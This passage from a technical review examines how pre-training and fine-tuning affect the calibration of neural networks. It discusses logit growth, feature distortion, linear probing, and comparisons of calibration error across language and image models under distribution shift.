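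A small penalty has little effect on confidence. In the earlier example with one weight and one training example, adding $\gamma w^2$ to the cross-entropy with $\gamma = 0.0001$ gives an optimal logit of about 6.6 and a confidence of 0.9987. A penalty 100 times stronger gives a logit of 2.8 and a confidence of 0.94. Another remedy is a loss whose gradient becomes zero once an example is classified correctly by a large enough margin. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) shows that weights grow without bound under the logistic loss but not under a loss with this property.

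Label noise can limit a network's confidence or make it too high. If 5% of the training labels are wrong and the network has not fitted them, very large logits increase the training loss. If every prediction has the same confidence, the loss is lowest when that confidence is 0.95. If training continues until the network has memorised the wrong labels too, the loss no longer limits the size of the logits. The same noisy dataset can therefore produce a well-calibrated network after two epochs and an overconfident one after twenty.

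None of these theorems models pre-training, although recent experiments suggest that it matters. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on examples that match its knowledge from pre-training tends to cause overconfidence, while examples with new knowledge help calibration. Logit growth may explain this. If the model already answers an example correctly, training can reduce the loss there by making it more confident, whereas learning a new fact requires changing its answer. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) finds that networks are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning, and that later training adds little accuracy but much calibration error.

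Fine-tuning does not always push confidence close to one. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights to predict which content users would like. The model had an ECE of only 0.0056, and its mean confidence was 0.78 on right answers and 0.66 on wrong ones. People's likes are hard to predict, so near-certain predictions would raise the training loss unless the model had memorised the likes in its training data.

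## Experiments that follow a network through fine-tuning

To find out whether confidence also keeps rising in real pre-trained networks, researchers measure a network's confidence, accuracy and features at intervals during fine-tuning.

### Confidence on related and unrelated text

He et al. followed RoBERTa-base, a language model pre-trained to fill in masked words. Before fine-tuning it, they measured its calibration on this task, in which it chooses each missing word from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The table gives its ECE in percentage points.

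| Text | 15% masked | 30% masked | 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| Question pairs from Quora (QQP) | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 |
| Sentence pairs from Twitter | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 |

Pre-training masked only 15% of the tokens, so the small rise at 50% suggests that the network's confidence adapts well to missing information. The network was less well calibrated on Twitter text, but its confidence was still useful there.

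He and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on QQP for three epochs and tracked its average confidence on the same three kinds of text. Confidence rose on all three. On the unrelated Wikipedia passages, it was higher than on QQP throughout training and came close to 100% by the end.

Temperature scaling cannot correct this. In a two-class task, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change their order. A high temperature would lower confidence on the Wikipedia passages, but also on real question pairs. Early stopping doesn't help either, because the network was most confident on the passages at every stage.

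He and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the network forget features that had kept its confidence reasonable. They support this with two-dimensional plots of the features, in which texts from different sources are easy to tell apart before fine-tuning and much harder to tell apart afterwards. Such plots distort distances, so they are only suggestive.

The conclusion is an inference, because filling in words and judging question pairs are different tasks. The pre-trained network has no head for question pairs, so nobody can measure how well calibrated it was on them before fine-tuning. Even if it forgot nothing, it could be calibrated on words because it trained on an enormous number of them, and overconfident on pairs because it made several passes over a much smaller dataset.

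The near-certainty on Wikipedia passages could also have a less worrying explanation. A network that answers "different" whenever it finds no matching question would be almost certain about a passage with no second question in it, and this answer is not clearly wrong. The choice of dataset also matters, because He and colleagues picked QQP for the case study after it showed an especially large difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution calibration.

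### Confidence after accuracy stops improving

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, used a form of fine-tuning that stays closer to pre-training. They put each input into a template with a blank and trained the network to fill the blank with a word that stands for the label. For a film review, the template began "It was", and the word was "good" or "bad". This method keeps the original word-prediction head instead of adding a new one with random weights. They updated all the weights of RoBERTa-base and of T5-base, another language model, on four classification tasks, and varied the number of training examples and steps.

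Fine-tuning went through two stages. At first, accuracy and confidence both rose, and the ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so the ECE grew. Logit growth would produce this pattern, which appeared even though the head was not randomly initialised. Overconfidence can therefore arise without replacing the head, although replacing it may make the overconfidence worse.

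After full training on MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset, T5 was right 86.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.9%. Its confidence averaged 96.5% on right answers and 84.1% on wrong ones. On ANLI, a set of harder examples that people wrote with a model in the loop, it was right 31.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing at random among the three classes, and its average confidence was 85.6%.

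Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models do not learn to become calibrated during fine-tuning. Part of their evidence is that confidence in wrong answers rises throughout training, but this can happen in a perfectly calibrated network. Suppose a network gives every answer the same confidence, always equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, so does its confidence in wrong answers, while its ECE stays at zero. The growing ECE in the later stage is much stronger evidence of miscalibration.

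In the same study, Chen and colleagues partly checked the result of He and colleagues on unrelated text. They gave passages from novels and strings of random words to the fine-tuned T5 and measured its average confidence.

| Fine-tuning task | Text from that task | Passages from novels | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (2 classes) | 98.0 | 93.4 | 84.5 |
| Topic of questions (10 classes) | 82.8 | 47.6 | 57.0 |

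Confidence on meaningless input is again far too high, but in both rows it is lower than on familiar text. He and colleagues found the reverse on QQP. The two experiments differ in the network, the head and whether the inputs come in pairs, so it is unclear which difference matters. Overconfidence on unrelated text seems to be common, but models may be more confident on it than on the task itself only with QQP or sentence pairs.

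Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 on a difficult sentiment dataset and tested it on two easier ones. Its ECE fell from 8.4 to 4.5 points on one and rose slightly, to 8.7, on the other. A change of dataset therefore doesn't always harm calibration, because accuracy can rise closer to the model's confidence when the new inputs are easier.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

The idea that fine-tuning damages pre-trained features has a more exact form. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a network with two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features $Bx$, and the head $v$ turns these into a prediction $v^{\top}Bx$. With squared error, the gradient of the training loss with respect to $B$ is

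$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v^{\top}Bx_i - y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^{\top}$$

Every term ends in a training input $x_i^{\top}$. If a new input $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $x_i^{\top}u = 0$ for every $i$, and the gradient steps don't change its features $Bu$. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head adapts to those changes, so its weights no longer suit the unchanged features of $u$. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

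In a small example of the effect, inputs have two coordinates, the right answer is their sum, and the pre-trained network computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. A head of $v = 1$ then gives the right answer everywhere. All the training inputs have $x_2 = 0$, so fine-tuning can change $v$ and $b_1$ but not $b_2$. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays constant as $v$ and $b_1$ change, and training ends when $vb_1 = 1$.

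| Starting head | Final head $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Prediction for the input (1, 0) | Prediction for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct prediction is 1 in both of the last two columns. All three runs fit the training data perfectly, but only the run that starts from the right head predicts correctly in the unfamiliar direction. In the other two, the head never reaches 1 during training, so stopping early wouldn't help.

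Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the head starts from random values, full fine-tuning has a positive error outside the training directions throughout training, except in special cases where the features line up exactly with the training data or are at right angles to it. Linear probing has no such error. This suggests training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. With perfect features, the second stage changes nothing because there is no error left to correct.

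When the pre-trained features are imperfect, linear probing may be unable to fit even the training distribution, while full fine-tuning can adjust the features to fit it. The theory therefore predicts that full fine-tuning will do better than linear probing on familiar inputs and worse on very different ones.

### Accuracy on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on image networks with ten out-of-distribution test sets. For example, they fine-tuned on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

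| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were built to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible, so the theory would not predict much harm there. DomainNet, where linear probing led by 24 points, raises the average gap from 5.0 points to 6.9. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning was the best method or within the margin of error on all ten shifts.

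Stopping early made little difference, as the theory predicts. Even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. When they repeated one comparison with a pre-trained network whose features were worse, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on both familiar and shifted images.

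The feature measurements support the theory's account of probing first more strongly than its prediction that full fine-tuning does not move features in unfamiliar directions. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, almost 90% as far. Real shifted images evidently have a lot in common with the training images. Probing first reduced both distances by a factor of more than 15.

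These results are all about accuracy, so they don't show that feature distortion causes overconfidence. The small example suggests that it need not, because distortion can make the network either underconfident or overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If the prediction for the unfamiliar input were a logit, it would be too small with a starting head of 0 and too large with a starting head of 2.

### What probing first does to confidence

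*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives evidence that feature distortion doesn't fully explain poor calibration. If distortion were the main cause, probing before fine-tuning should improve calibration along with accuracy. The paper ranked linear probing, full fine-tuning, and probing followed by fine-tuning on each of several datasets, then averaged the ranks. Probing first ranked best for accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. But full fine-tuning ranked better for calibration on shifted data, and linear probing ranked better for calibration on familiar data. Probing first still had the best average rank over all the measures, and ranks don't show how large the differences were.

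Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, offer a reason why the two can come apart. They approximate fine-tuning by a first-order expansion around its starting point, which is reasonable if the weights do not move far. The features of an input $x$ then change by

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^{\top}\delta_i$$

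where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the head at the start, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label of example $i$ and the predicted probabilities. The matrix $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly a step on example $i$ affects the features of $x$.

Probing first makes $\delta_i$ smaller, because the head already predicts well, and this reduces the change in the features. It also makes the head larger, because training with cross-entropy enlarges the logits. The change in the features is proportional to the size of the head, $V_0$. The logits equal the head times the features, so the change in the logits that comes through the features is proportional to the square of that size. If the head doubles in size, the features need to move only half as far to produce the same change in the logits.

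Linear probing before full fine-tuning protects the pre-trained features partly by enlarging the head's weights, which also produces larger logits and higher confidence. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments with a transformer on a text-inference dataset, the head's weights grew under full fine-tuning, LoRA and linear probing, but grew by far the most under linear probing. They find that this growth can worsen calibration and that temperature scaling corrects the problem. A developer who probes first should probably refit the temperature after fine-tuning.

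Head size can't be the whole explanation, though. Linear probing also enlarges the head, yet it ranked best for calibration on familiar data in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, possibly because a head trained on frozen features still makes mistakes on the training set, which limits its confidence. Full fine-tuning after linear probing can remove those mistakes while starting from logits that are already large.

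Protecting the features completely is not always desirable either. Ren, Guo and colleagues point out in *How to Prepare your Task-head for Finetuning* that training the head until it converges leaves almost no gradient for the features, although a new task usually requires them to adapt. A shorter probing stage lets them adapt more.

### Accuracy lost to mismatched logits

Accuracy can drop after fine-tuning even when the features haven't got worse. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took networks that could already recognise many classes and fine-tuned them on new kinds of image, using only about half of the classes. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on paintings, cartoons and sketches. They kept the pre-trained head, so the network could still predict the classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the fine-tuned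 classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

To find out whether the features had deteriorated, Mai and colleagues replaced the head with a simple rule. They averaged the features of some held-out images of each class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. With this rule, accuracy on the classes absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after it, so the features had improved even for those classes.

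The fault lay in the logits. The softmax probability of an absent class $c$ is a product of two factors:

$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{absent} \mid x)\;p(c \mid x, \text{absent})$$

The first factor is the total probability that the network gives to all the absent classes, and the second is the share of $c$ within that total. Mai and colleagues found that the absent class with the largest share was still the right one about as often as before fine-tuning, or more often. But the first factor fell sharply, so the network classified almost every image of an absent class as one of the classes in the fine-tuning set.

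Cross-entropy explains the collapse because, on each training example, gradient descent raises the logit of the correct class and lowers all the others, including those of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues observed that the head's weights for the absent classes all changed in nearly the same direction, which lowered their logits together without changing their order.

The remedy is to add one constant $\gamma$ to the logits of all the absent classes. With the value of $\gamma$ that worked best on the test data, accuracy on the absent classes recovered to 47.6%, while accuracy on the others fell from 81.3% to 73.6%. Developers would have to estimate $\gamma$ without such data. One method, which treats some of the fine-tuned classes as if they were absent, gave 54.0% on the absent classes and 60.1% on the others. But on another group of datasets, the same method lowered overall accuracy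 from 62.8% to 57.4%.

"Calibrated" in the title refers to this constant, not to agreement between confidence and accuracy. Adding $\gamma$ changes many of the network's answers, which temperature scaling never does. Mai and colleagues chose $\gamma$ to improve accuracy, so the corrected probabilities could still be badly overconfident.

The good result also depends on how the network is fine-tuned. Mai and colleagues measured performance across all values of $\gamma$ by the area under a curve of accuracy on absent classes against accuracy on fine-tuned ones. On a dataset of office and household objects, this area was about 0.5 before fine-tuning and rose to 0.63 with stochastic gradient descent. With Adam at its default learning rate and no weight decay, it fell to 0.24, and no choice of $\gamma$ could make up for the loss. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of 100 brought the area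 back to 0.63. Fine-tuning on only five classes also reduced accuracy among the absent ones, especially if the five were similar to each other.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Kumar and colleagues and Mai and colleagues appear to disagree about whether fine-tuning harms features, but their explanations rest on the same equation. In a linear network, one gradient step changes the features of any input $x$ by

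$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training example $i$. If $x$ has nothing in common with the training inputs, all the products $x_i^{\top}x$ are zero and its features are left behind, as in the account of Kumar and colleagues. If $x$ resembles some training inputs, its features move with theirs. Mai and colleagues suggest that this is why a network fine-tuned on sketches of some animals also gets better features for sketches of others.

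Mai and colleagues tested new classes in the same style as the fine-tuning images, while Kumar and colleagues mostly tested the same classes in a different style, place or subtype. Fine-tuning on sketches could easily improve the features of all sketches and still leave the head poorly matched to the features of photographs. Mai and colleagues also started from a pre-trained head, which should reduce distortion if that head is reasonably close to the right one.

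There is still disagreement over how to interpret lost accuracy. The nearest-average test could be applied to the networks of Kumar and colleagues, but it would need care. In the small example with a starting head of 0, the features end with $b_1 = 1.27$ and $b_2 = 1$. A new head fitted only to the unfamiliar direction would be perfect there, so the features would seem undamaged, even though no single head is right in both directions. A fair test would therefore fit one head to familiar and shifted data together and check whether it matches a head on the pre-trained features.

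Mai and colleagues' experiment shows that fine-tuning with cross-entropy moves probability from classes missing from the fine-tuning data to the classes present in it, even when the network's features can still tell the missing classes apart. In ordinary fine-tuning the developer discards the old head, so a classifier for deer, foxes and badgers has no "wolf" logit to raise by adding a constant. If the features indicate that an animal is a wolf, the user can learn of this only through lower confidence in deer, fox and badger, which the training loss does nothing to encourage.

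## Comparisons across models, datasets and shifts

Researchers train many models and compare them on the same test sets to find out whether a larger pre-trained network, or one trained from scratch, would have been better calibrated. Following one network through fine-tuning shows when its confidence rises, but doesn't allow this comparison.

### Early results, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Depth, width, weight decay and batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a network) all affected calibration. A 110-layer image network was more accurate than LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, but had a much higher ECE. This suggested that calibration gets worse as networks grow. However, the image networks were trained from random weights, so the effect of pre-training remained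 unknown.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) measured that effect with image networks of a single design. Some were trained from scratch for 100 epochs. Others were pre-trained on downsized ImageNet photographs, and then all their weights were fine-tuned, for 10 epochs on the two CIFAR datasets and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The calibration error is a version of ECE whose bins adapt to the data. The AUROC in the table, in per cent, measures how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, such as textures or random noise.

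| Dataset | Calibration error, from scratch | Calibration error, pre-trained | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 71.8 | 73.9 |

Pre-training more than halved the calibration error on every dataset. A second measure, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, also fell by at least half. The choice of pre-training images made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the second measure was 6.4 when training from scratch, 2.9 after pre-training on ImageNet and 3.1 after pre-training on photographs of places.

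Some of the gain may come from shorter training. The fine-tuned networks were trained for 10 or 20 epochs and the others for 100, which gave the others' logits much longer to grow. A developer benefits either way, because pre-training makes the short run possible. But the experiment does not separate the effect of better features from that of fewer epochs. Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration only on test images from the fine-tuning source.

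*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* extended the comparison to text and to unfamiliar data. Its two fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa, have nearly 300 times as many weights as DA, the smaller of its two older models. The table gives the ECE on the fine-tuning dataset, then on another dataset for the same task. The commonsense task is to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence.

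| Model | Inference (SNLI, then MNLI) | Paraphrase (Quora, then Twitter) | Commonsense (SWAG, then HellaSWAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02, 8.79 | 3.37, 9.79 | 5.98, 40.37 |
| ESIM | 1.33, 12.78 | 3.65, 8.38 | 7.01, 19.57 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 2.54, 7.03 | 2.71, 8.51 | 2.49, 12.62 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 1.93, 3.62 | 2.33, 9.55 | 1.76, 11.93 |

RoBERTa had the lowest ECE in four of the six tests. The exceptions were SNLI, where both older models did better, and the Twitter pairs, where ESIM had the lowest ECE and pre-training brought no clear advantage. The older models also benefit from some pre-training, since their GloVe word vectors were learned from a large body of text, so the comparison may understate what pre-training contributes.

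*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, also from 2020, found the opposite when it compared fine-tuned BERT with a small convolutional network on messages from 15 online newsgroups. BERT was more accurate, at 87.4% against 83.9%, but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5 points against 4.0. BERT also made high-confidence predictions on messages from five newsgroups absent from the training data, for which every possible answer was wrong.

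The researchers attribute this to the size of the language model, which can easily overfit a small labelled dataset. Size alone cannot be the reason, because BERT's ECE was only about 2.5 on the three familiar datasets in the previous table. The amount of labelled data is a more likely reason. The newsgroup task had 7,010 training messages and allowed up to ten epochs, while SWAG has more than 70,000 training examples. BERT's ECE was between 6.7 and 11.6 across all six of the study's datasets, none of which had more than 22,552 training texts.

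That explanation fits the theory of logit growth, but the evidence for it is weak. The six tasks also have more classes, between 8 and 134, and BERT makes more mistakes on them. Within the six, calibration did not reliably improve with more data. The ECE was 10.5 with 20,000 Yahoo questions and 6.8 with 16,794 scientific articles.

### How far confidence falls when accuracy falls

RoBERTa's ECE rose from 1.76 on SWAG to 11.93 on HellaSWAG, while its accuracy fell from 82.45% to 41.68%. If its confidence had stayed the same, its ECE on HellaSWAG would have been about 40, so its confidence must have fallen too. We can roughly estimate how far from the published figures.

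Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE. The difference between the two is the weighted average of the gaps in the bins, with their signs, and the ECE is the same average with the signs removed:

$$\big|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\big| = \Big|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)\Big| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

On SWAG, RoBERTa's mean confidence was therefore between 80.7% and 84.2%. On HellaSWAG it was at most 53.6%, the sum of its accuracy (41.68%) and its calibration error (11.93 points). Its confidence fell by at least 27 points while its accuracy fell by 41, so about two thirds of the drop in confidence needed to match the drop in accuracy happened without any method designed to produce it.

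If every bin on the unfamiliar data was overconfident, mean confidence there equals accuracy plus ECE, and the same calculation gives a range for each task. The assumption is reasonable because the temperatures that would have suited the unfamiliar datasets were all above 1 (1.25 for inference, 2.79 for paraphrase and 2.77 for commonsense), which means the logits were too large.

| Task | Fall in RoBERTa's accuracy | Change in its mean confidence |
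|---|---|---|
| Inference | 12.4 | Down by 6.9 to 10.8 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | Up by 2.8 to 7.5 |
| Commonsense | 40.8 | Down by 27.1 to 30.6 |

The paraphrase result is the most worrying of the three, although its ECE is lower than the one for commonsense. RoBERTa made more mistakes on the Twitter pairs than on the Quora pairs, but was apparently more confident on the Twitter pairs. Judged by average confidence alone, the new data would have looked easier. On the same two datasets, He and colleagues saw confidence rise throughout fine-tuning.

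Training from scratch can produce a much larger error of this kind. DA's accuracy fell from 46.8% on SWAG to 32.5% on HellaSWAG. If its errors on HellaSWAG were also all overconfidence, its mean confidence rose from at most 53% to about 73%. But HellaSWAG is unusually hard because its wrong answers were chosen to exploit the statistical biases of pre-trained models. A hospital or a wildlife survey would rarely meet a shift this severe.

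### Larger and smaller language models

Comparing only BERT and RoBERTa is not enough to tell whether calibration depends on the design of the pre-trained model. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared five designs in two sizes, as part of a benchmark of 120 combinations of models and methods. They fine-tuned each model with cross-entropy for up to five epochs and repeated every run six times. Their tasks were sentiment analysis, where the data shifted from film reviews to restaurant reviews, inference, where it shifted from MNLI to SNLI, and commonsense reasoning, with the same pair of datasets as above.

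All five designs had a higher ECE on the unfamiliar dataset than on the familiar one, and their order stayed much the same from task to task. BERT had the highest ECE on familiar data and the smallest pre-training corpus, at 16 gigabytes, compared with 85 for DeBERTa and 161 for the other three. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus may improve calibration.

XLNet, ELECTRA and RoBERTa were pre-trained on the same amount of text, so corpus size can't explain the differences in their calibration. XLNet's ECE rose the most under the shift, while ELECTRA's was the lowest or close to the lowest throughout. XLNet learned to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA learned to spot words that another model had replaced. The researchers think these pre-training tasks matter, but the models' designs also differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

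ELECTRA did best at ranking its answers too, although the measure behind this claim favours accurate models. Xiao and colleagues count the share of all pairs of test cases in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. For a model with accuracy $a$, and leaving ties aside, this share is

$$a(1-a)\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$$

For two models with the same AUROC of 0.80, the metric is 0.032 if accuracy is 80% and 0.018 if accuracy is 90%. The second model would look much better at ranking only because it made fewer mistakes. ELECTRA also had the lowest error rate, so its lead in ranking may be smaller than it appears.

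The larger versions, with about 340 million weights instead of about 120 million, were better calibrated on unfamiliar data. They were slightly worse calibrated on familiar data, except in commonsense reasoning, where they were much better. On unfamiliar data, models with a lower error rate tended to have a lower ECE. These results are a good reason to choose the larger version if the inputs are expected to change, and Xiao and colleagues recommend it if the budget allows.

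### One hundred pre-trained image models

Naganuma and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on images. Their 100 pre-trained models, whose accuracy results appear in the discussion of DomainBed, have between 3 million and 600 million weights. They include older convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet, newer ones such as ConvNeXt, and vision transformers. Most were pre-trained on versions of ImageNet with between 1.4 million and 14 million images. The researchers avoided most models pre-trained on billions of images, because those images might include examples like the test data.

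The researchers fine-tuned every model on four datasets from DomainBed and on Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. They held out one domain of each dataset for testing and trained on the others for 5,000 steps with batches of 32 images. For each model they tried eight learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, and kept the setting with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains.

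On the held-out domains, ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, so each doubling in model size lowered it by roughly the same number of points. Among models of the same architecture, those pre-trained on more data also had a lower ECE. The researchers repeated the measurements with adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of cases, and got nearly the same values.

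Both trends contradict the simple reading of Guo and colleagues' result, that bigger networks have worse probabilities, but that result came from test data drawn from the training source. Naganuma and colleagues tested on new domains, and note that earlier work on familiar data found that ECE rises with model size. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar data in most of their language tasks. Larger models therefore seem to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar inputs but better calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

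The number of weights is only a rough guide. The VGG models have more than 130 million weights each but do not follow the trend, nor do the MLP-Mixers, which use no convolutions or attention. Both families also have low accuracy on ImageNet, where the larger MLP-Mixer gets 72.1% of images right and the smaller one 76.6%. EfficientNets were poorly calibrated on the new domains despite high ImageNet accuracy, perhaps because an automatic search had fitted their design to ImageNet.

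This agrees with an earlier comparison of image classifiers by Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the most recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the differences, so they concluded that architecture is a major influence.

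### Lower ECE through higher accuracy

The larger models in Naganuma and colleagues' study also made fewer mistakes on the held-out domains, which alone could lower their ECE. The researchers report the following accuracies for three of the models on PACS, with art as the held-out domain.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on art | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
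| ResNet-50 | 26 | 96.5 | 82.8 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 96.5 | 89.2 | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 89 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 4.3 |

If each model were perfectly calibrated on its training domains and kept the same mean confidence on art, the last column would be its lowest possible ECE on art. This minimum falls from 13.6 to 4.3 points across the three models, even though in this example none of them lowers its mean confidence on art.

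A lower ECE is useful whatever its cause, because the stated probabilities are closer to the model's actual accuracy. But it doesn't show that a larger model is better at lowering its confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Naganuma and colleagues infer that large-scale pre-training reduces overconfidence on new domains. Their figures support this in that the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks, but higher accuracy alone could account for the change.

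Naganuma and colleagues warn that ECE can also be misleading when accuracy is low. A network that guessed at random among DomainNet's 345 classes, giving each the same probability, would have an ECE close to zero. They therefore advise comparing ECE only among models with high accuracy. On Camelyon17, by contrast, every model got more than 90% right with an ECE near zero, which left little room for differences.

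The main results use one held-out domain per dataset, and the choice of domain could matter. DomainNet's test domain, clip art, is no harder on average than its training domains. ResNet-50 classified 57.0% of the clip art images correctly, compared with 52.1% of the validation images from the training domains, which include rough sketches from a drawing game. Naganuma and colleagues repeated the OfficeHome and PACS experiments with other held-out domains and found similar trends, except in two domains where most models did so well that size made little difference.

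The study also provides less evidence about the fine-tuning recipe than about the choice of model. Its evidence on weight decay is much weaker than its evidence on model size, because the researchers write in one place that stronger weight decay improved calibration and in another that they could find no clear trend in ECE across weight decay settings.

### The baseline behind each result

Some of these studies seem to show that fine-tuned networks are well calibrated and others that they are not. Much of this conflict arises because the studies compare the fine-tuned network with different baselines. On MNLI, for example, fine-tuned RoBERTa had an ECE of 3.62, which is much better than ESIM's 12.78 on the same data but nearly twice RoBERTa's own 1.93 on SNLI. A paper could truthfully report either an improvement from pre-training or a loss of calibration under shift.

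Neither figure shows whether fine-tuning damaged RoBERTa's calibration. That would require a comparison with its ECE on the same task before fine-tuning, but the model had no head for the task then.

Fine-tuned networks usually do better than networks trained from scratch. The largest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It covers 420 models trained on eight image tasks with realistic shifts, for example camera traps in new locations, or hospitals that use different scanners for mammograms or different stains for tissue samples. The models include six architectures trained from random weights and fine-tuned versions of several recent pre-trained image encoders, such as DINOv2, SigLIP and the image half of CLIP.

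The fine-tuned models were better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, on familiar and shifted data. This held for plain cross-entropy, for training losses that discourage high confidence and for several corrections applied after training. Model size is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the networks trained from scratch included a vision transformer of the same "base" class as the fine-tuned DINOv2 model. Higher accuracy under shift may explain part of it, as it may in the study by Naganuma and colleagues.

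For most developers, training from scratch is no longer a serious alternative to fine-tuning, so comparing the two reassures them about pre-training but doesn't tell them whether the resulting probabilities are good enough to use. The exceptions also arise in common situations, such as the newsgroup task with its few thousand labelled messages.

### Familiar and shifted data

A network is usually worse calibrated on shifted data than on familiar data. This held for all five designs in Xiao and colleagues' study and for every model in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. One exception is Chen and colleagues' T5, whose ECE fell on one dataset that was easier than the fine-tuning data.

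Distribution shift does not seem to worsen calibration in some recent image models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to the pictures. Older models had a higher ECE on the corrupted images than on the originals, as expected, but current-generation models had a substantially lower one. The current models also stayed well calibrated on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are especially hard to classify.

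The same study reports that shifts generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the architectures. The two findings are consistent if the newer models were underconfident before the shift. Suppose a model is right on 85% of the original images with a mean confidence of 77%. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 65% and its confidence to 63%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2. Its confidence still falls by less than its accuracy, as in an older model, but here this offsets most of the original underconfidence.

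| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident model, original images | 85 | 77 | −8 |
| Underconfident model, corrupted images | 65 | 63 | −2 |
| Overconfident model, original images | 85 | 89 | +4 |
| Overconfident model, corrupted images | 65 | 75 | +10 |

In this invented example, both models' confidence falls by 14 points while their accuracy falls by 20. A developer who saw only the ECE would think that the first model handled the corruption well and the second did not. Under a more severe shift, the first model would become overconfident too. It is therefore worth reporting accuracy and mean confidence separately, or at least the sign of the gap between them.

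ImageNet-C results also call for caution. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that findings on artificial corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts, so they chose changes in scanner, stain and camera location instead. ImageNet classifiers are also trained on large datasets, so they may behave differently from a network trained for several passes over a few thousand labelled examples.

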